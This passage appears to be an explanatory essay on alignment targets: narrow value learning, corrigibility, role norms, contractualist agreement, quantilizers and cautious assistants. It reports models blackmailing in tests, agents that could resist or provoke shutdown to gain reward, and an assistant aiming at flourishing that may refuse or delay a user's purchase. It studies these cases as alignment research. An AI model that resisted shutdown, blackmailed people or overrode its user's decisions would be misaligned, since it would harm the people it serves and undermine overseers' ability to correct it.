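In the second row, every example showed an AI declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test, but the rate fell by only a third. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values worked far better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although they looked least like the test. In them, a person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. The model trained on the advice examples also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas like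 those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the better examples extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. So the examples probably differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained those values. The quality of the explanation mattered too. A model rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training.

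Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the principles themselves, using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories could show a character's reasons as well as its actions. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the texts were not about blackmail. For teaching the facts of the constitution, ordinary documents worked better than the same content formatted as a chat. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

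This is good evidence that written principles can influence behaviour well beyond the cases they mention. But almost everyone condemns blackmail, and pretraining data includes a great deal about why it is wrong, so the principles only have to make the model act on a concept it has already learned. A value that is disputed or rare in the training data would be a harder test.

A model can also learn what its constitution says without adopting it. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. Yet they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". This was true even of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never blackmailed in these tests.

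## Which simpler goals have been proposed in place of full preferences?

Several researchers would give an AI system a goal such as finishing the task at hand or staying under human control, and leave most questions about what is good to people. A long constitution, by contrast, still describes what a good agent would care about.

### Learning the task at hand

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind training from human feedback, distinguished two kinds of value learning in 2015, and Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* sets out his argument. An ambitious value learner works out what someone wants in the very long term, and could keep pursuing those goals even if the person died tomorrow. A narrow value learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a bug without causing new ones. It may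 correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

Ambitious learning, unlike narrow learning, needs answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's and which creatures matter. Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants in these cases, and he is unsure how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

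He also raises the main objection, which is that a capable machine could make far better long-term plans than people can. People will eventually want those plans, but a system that makes only the improvements they can easily recognise will not supply them. Christiano replies that some ordinary aims are already far-reaching, such as keeping control of one's AI systems, gaining resources and understanding better what one wants. A narrow learner could use all its ingenuity to pursue these. It could also catch people's errors while they deliberate about their long-term values, leaving them to settle those questions themselves.

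These goals are weak because they are mostly means to other ends. Marklund and colleagues' imagined therapist did harm by treating a means as an end, repeating the first exercise indefinitely. A narrow learner could make the same mistake because, by design, it doesn't learn what its goals are for. If it has learned that its owner wants dollars but not why, it could go on collecting them after the currency collapses. With an ordinary assistant, the owner would notice and say so, but a system that used all its ingenuity might do a lot of damage first. The approach therefore seems safest over short periods, with a person nearby who remembers what the goals are for.

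### Accepting correction as the only goal

A corrigible system lets people correct it, change its goals and switch it off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the system's overriding goal. The system would aim to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would do everything else, such as making tea or curing diseases, because they had asked.

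A corrigible system has to learn who its principals are, what they mean by their instructions and how to leave them in control. Max Harms argues that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so less information has to reach the machine intact. He also thinks small errors would be easier to recover from, because a system with a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility might still let people repair it, while one with a slightly wrong idea of the good may have reason to stop them.

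*0. CAST*, the overview of Harms's series on the idea, warns against training corrigibility as one desirable trait among many, because no fixed reward for accepting shutdown works for every task. Suppose an agent gets 50 points if it complies with a shutdown, or the value of its task if it finishes. It gains by resisting shutdown when the task is worth 100 points, and by provoking people into switching it off when the task is worth 10.

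Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, released in September 2026, ranks goals instead of weighing them. According to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links it to growing concern in the industry.

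Under a strict ranking that puts human control first, no task is valuable enough to justify resisting shutdown. But training usually works through numerical scores, so a model might instead learn to give human control a very large weight. It would look the same as a model with a strict ranking until a task was valuable enough to outweigh human control.

The mathematics of corrigibility has also proved easy to get wrong. Harms proposed measuring a person's power by how much difference their requests make. Suppose a homeowner wants a blue house. Using the preferences of someone who wants red, the formula takes the value of the outcome if the owner insincerely asks for red, then subtracts the value if the owner sincerely asks for blue. Let a red house be worth 1, a blue house 0 and a burnt-down house −10. An obedient agent scores 1 − 0 = 1. An agent that paints the house red after an insincere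 request but burns it down after a sincere one scores 1 − (−10) = 11. Most requests are sincere, so the higher-scoring agent would usually burn the house down.

Harms noticed the error about a year after publishing the formula, and none of the other researchers who read it seem to have spotted it. He has discarded the formula but still favours corrigibility as the target. He is now less hopeful that developers could reach it through a series of small repairs, because a small change to a network can greatly change how corrigible it is. Developers may also run out of visible faults to repair long before the system is safe.

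Experiments might help, but according to Wilbin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a more concrete method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one without reducing performance. The agent predicts the reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. Suppose an agent would get a reward of 10 if its goal stays the same and 4 if people change it, and both are equally likely. An ordinary agent expects 7 on average, so it could gain 3 by blocking the change. After the transformation, the agent counts 10 either way and gains nothing by blocking.

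An agent that accepts correction can still have a bad goal. If it maximised happiness alone, it would still reduce beauty to its minimum unless somebody noticed and intervened. Corrigibility also protects only the agent's principals. If they are cruel or foolish, the agent will help them carry out their plans more effectively, and its goal gives no weight to the people they harm.

### Following the norms of a role

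In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, much as a new accountant needs to know what a good accountant does, but not everything the employer wants from life. They think everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards.

Some researchers regard preferences as the wrong target even for a learner with unlimited data. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often differently in different contexts, and that a preference doesn't show whether it is acceptable. They would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure their values on one scale. A general assistant would instead aim to act as a good assistant should. For example, a student may want a tutor to write an essay for them, but a good tutor would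 refuse.

Role-specific standards ease the problem of sharing one target among many people, because a tutor, a translator and a triage nurse can follow different standards and nobody has to merge everyone's preferences into a single score. Pretraining data also includes a great deal of text about how people in familiar jobs should behave.

The target is much simpler for a translator than for a general assistant. An assistant may have to deal with divorces, medical emergencies and elections, and knowing what a good assistant would do in each case takes much of the moral knowledge that the designer hoped to leave out. The norms of human roles also depend on human limits. A lawyer is allowed to argue as hard as possible for one client because the other side has a lawyer of roughly similar ability. If one side had a far more capable AI lawyer, the same norm could produce very unfair results.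 People would have to negotiate new norms for such roles, and anyone excluded from the negotiation could lose out.

### Approximating an agreement

Contractualists ground morality in what people would agree to on fair terms. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take this agreement as the ideal, but accept that an AI system cannot gather everyone affected by each decision. They propose that it approximate the agreement, putting in more effort when the stakes are higher.

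One way to score an agreement is to multiply the amounts each person gains compared with having no agreement. If two flatmates each gain 3 from a way of sharing chores, it scores 9. If one gains 5 and the other 1, it scores 5, and if one gains nothing, it scores zero. For the 100 people who had to share an assistant, the highest-scoring agreement would use style B 40 per cent of the time, which gives the same result on average as following a randomly chosen person.

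The system then picks a method $m$ for reaching a decision:

$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is the gain to person $i$, and $C$ measures the resources and effort the method requires, including computation and the trouble of consulting people. The most demanding method is to bring people together to bargain. Less demanding ones include simulating the negotiation, imagining what would happen if everybody acted the same way, and applying a rule from an earlier agreement. Levine and colleagues call the approximations "proxy-targets".

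Suppose a rule gives an expected score of 6 with a penalty of 0.1 for using it, and a simulated negotiation gives 6.5 with a penalty of 1. The rule is better, with a net score of 5.9 compared with 5.5. In an unusual case where the simulation would find an arrangement worth 20, the simulation is better, with a net score of 19 compared with 5.9.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it is out of reach. In the hard half, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the easy half, it would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. When asked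 to choose a method first, the models tended to use rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones, and their accuracy and response length fell between those of the other two approaches. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained most from this prompt.

The researchers wrote the cases and defined the right answers as those a simulated negotiation would support, so it isn't surprising that simulating a negotiation worked. The experiment is evidence that models can match effort to difficulty, but not that the agreements are morally right.

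A system can apply rules better if it keeps them connected to their purpose. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour has accepted an invitation to a late party and consents to the noise, a system that understands the ban as a stand-in for their agreement can allow an exception. The law schools in Nguyen's example of value capture had no similar way to get from the ranking back to what it was supposed to measure.

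But a system that only imagines people's consent doesn't actually have it. The collaborator might be furious about the file. If justified exceptions are rare, most of the exceptions a system makes can be mistakes, as with the earlier system that broke a rule eleven times and was wrong in ten. The system must also judge the stakes before it decides how hard to think, and it can misjudge them, just as a caterer who hasn't thought of allergies will treat peanut sauce as an easy case. For new and important questions, Levine and colleagues would have people do the bargaining themselves, and they suggest taking many of the rules from democratic institutions.

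### Aiming for a mediocre success

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, offers a plan that he calls mediocre. Developers would take an AI system that had learned the concept of human flourishing from language, find the internal activity that represents the concept, and edit the system to value that activity very highly. Byrnes compares this to someone hearing their greatest hero declare that the moon is wonderful. The person may start gazing at it, collecting moon-themed cards and opposing anyone who wants to blow it up, although nobody told them to.

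Byrnes prefers human flourishing as a goal over something more refined, such as whatever humanity would want after ideal reflection, because people can recognise examples of flourishing. He has no idea what the refined goal would look like in practice, so he doubts a system could match real situations to it.

People have to choose the concept and check that they have found the right one, because the activity might instead represent somebody saying "human flourishing" in a video. After that, the plan leaves them very little to do, which makes it almost the opposite of corrigibility. If the system learns that the things the concept groups together don't always go together, it will decide for itself what to care about. It might also stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer resembles its idea of a human. Byrnes doesn't know whether the outcome would be good, but he sees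 no strong reason to think the plan would fail.

These five targets can lead to different responses to the same request. Suppose Maya asks an assistant to put all her family's savings into the shares of one company:

| Target | Plausible response |
|---|---|
| Her task at hand | Buys the shares, after pointing out a fee she has overlooked |
| Corrigibility | Explains the risk, then does as she decides and keeps the purchase easy to reverse |
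| Norms of a role | Follows the standards for financial advisers, which may require a formal warning |
| Approximate agreement | Considers whether her husband, who would share the loss, would consent |
| Human flourishing | May refuse, or delay the purchase, if it expects the family to suffer |

A system that aims to obey Maya needs to know less about what is good, but it leaves her family exposed to her mistakes. One that aims at flourishing could protect them from those mistakes, but it could also overrule Maya when she is right.

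### Searching less hard

Another approach keeps an imperfect proxy but limits how hard the system pursues it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping those actions in their usual proportions.

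Discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, this gives a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[\text{harm}]$$

With $q = 0.01$, expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. In the example of the assistant whose reward model gave its top score to a harmful answer that came up once in 10,000 replies, a maximiser would give that answer every time, while the quantilizer would give it once in 100 replies.

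Whether once in 100 is acceptable depends on the harm. If ordinary behaviour leads to a disaster once in a billion actions, the limit is one in ten million. The system also gives up performance. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the average gain over ordinary behaviour, in standard deviations, is as follows:

| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy gain | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
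| 1 | 0 | 1 time |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

A maximiser that searched a billion such actions would find one that scores about 6. At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer therefore gives up more than half of the possible gain in the proxy, which is a real loss if the proxy is right. It is also unlikely to choose a brilliant plan. If an ordinary researcher would find the best plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000.

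The limit applies to whatever the system samples. If it samples each step of a plan separately, and a disaster takes three particular steps, each step can become 100 times as likely and the disaster a million times as likely. Sampling whole plans avoids this but requires a reliable distribution of ordinary plans. If ordinary behaviour is already harmful, as it may be for people or animals whose interests are usually ignored, the quantilizer can make that harm considerably worse.

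### Asking about what the target leaves out

A system could also treat the importance of an omitted feature as unknown instead of zero, but this alone may change little. If true utility is a weighted sum, an agent that maximises expected utility will act exactly as if each weight were certain to equal its average. For example, if it thinks people are equally likely to love or hate a vase, the average weight is zero, and it will break the vase for the smallest gain elsewhere. To benefit from the uncertainty, the agent has to act cautiously or learn more about people's preferences.

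Suppose the caterer now knows that nut allergies exist. Peanut sauce makes the meal better by 1 for most guests, but does 1,000 units of harm to a guest with an allergy. Asking costs 0.5 in trouble, and a guest with an allergy will get the noodles without sauce. Asking is better than serving the sauce unasked if

$$\text{chance of an allergy} \times 1{,}000 > 0.5$$

or whenever the chance is above 1 in 2,000. The caterer can therefore skip most questions and still ask the important ones. Levine and colleagues' formula follows the same logic, since consulting people is worthwhile when the information is expected to improve the agreement by more than it costs. But a caterer who puts the chance at zero will never ask, however great the harm.

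Byrnes has defended a cautious assistant of this kind. Its user, Alice, tells it to help as much as it can, while being very sure to avoid anything she would regard as catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. Stuart Armstrong objected that an assistant able to recognise every unacceptable side effect of making tea would need to know so much about human preferences that it might as well learn them all. Byrnes replied that the developers' effort need not grow with the complexity of the norms, because a system that has watched enough human behaviour already has a concept of what people would find uncontroversial, and developers only have to give it the goal of staying within that concept.

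The reply is plausible if the concept is sound, but a system that searches for "uncontroversial" plans may find ones that fit its concept and violate something the concept missed. It is safer to generate plans in an ordinary way and use the concept to reject some of them. A cautious assistant may also be too timid to do anything useful, and doing nothing isn't safe when it is driving a car. It might phrase its questions to steer people's answers, and asking is of little help if people barely notice the difference between two options.

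### What would be good enough?

How much these simplifications matter depends on how good a future has to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, even if people avoid catastrophe and everyone becomes rich and free. They suggest that the value of the future may be like the product of many factors, such as who counts morally, how many beings exist and how people use resources in space, so a single factor near zero would bring the total near zero. If there are ten factors and each reaches 90 per cent of its best level, the product is only about 35 per cent of the best possible.

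Other proposals have less ambitious goals. Byrnes defines a good future as one much better than today's world. He agrees that an optimal future would be a much narrower target and has no plan for reaching it. The narrow learning that Christiano defends and the corrigibility that Harms argues for also don't require a system to know what the best future is. Both would keep people in control so that people can work that out and correct mistakes along the way.

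Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the result with. In Neth's terms, one side measures the loss from the best feasible state and the other from the present. But the power to correct is important on either view. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. An ambitious target has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the best future and otherwise ends in catastrophe, so its expected value is 10. A modest target has a 60 per cent chance of producing a decent future and otherwise also fails. Its expected value depends on how good "decent" is and on whether people can still improve things:

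| Value of a decent future | If it is permanent | If people have a 1 in 4 chance of improving it to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 17.3 |

If decent futures are worth 30, the modest target is better whether or not people can later improve on them. If they are worth only 5, which might be true if value is a product of many factors, the modest target is better only if people keep the power to improve on them and have more than about a 12 per cent chance of using it to reach the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge on the right values if left to themselves, so they would not assume even that chance.
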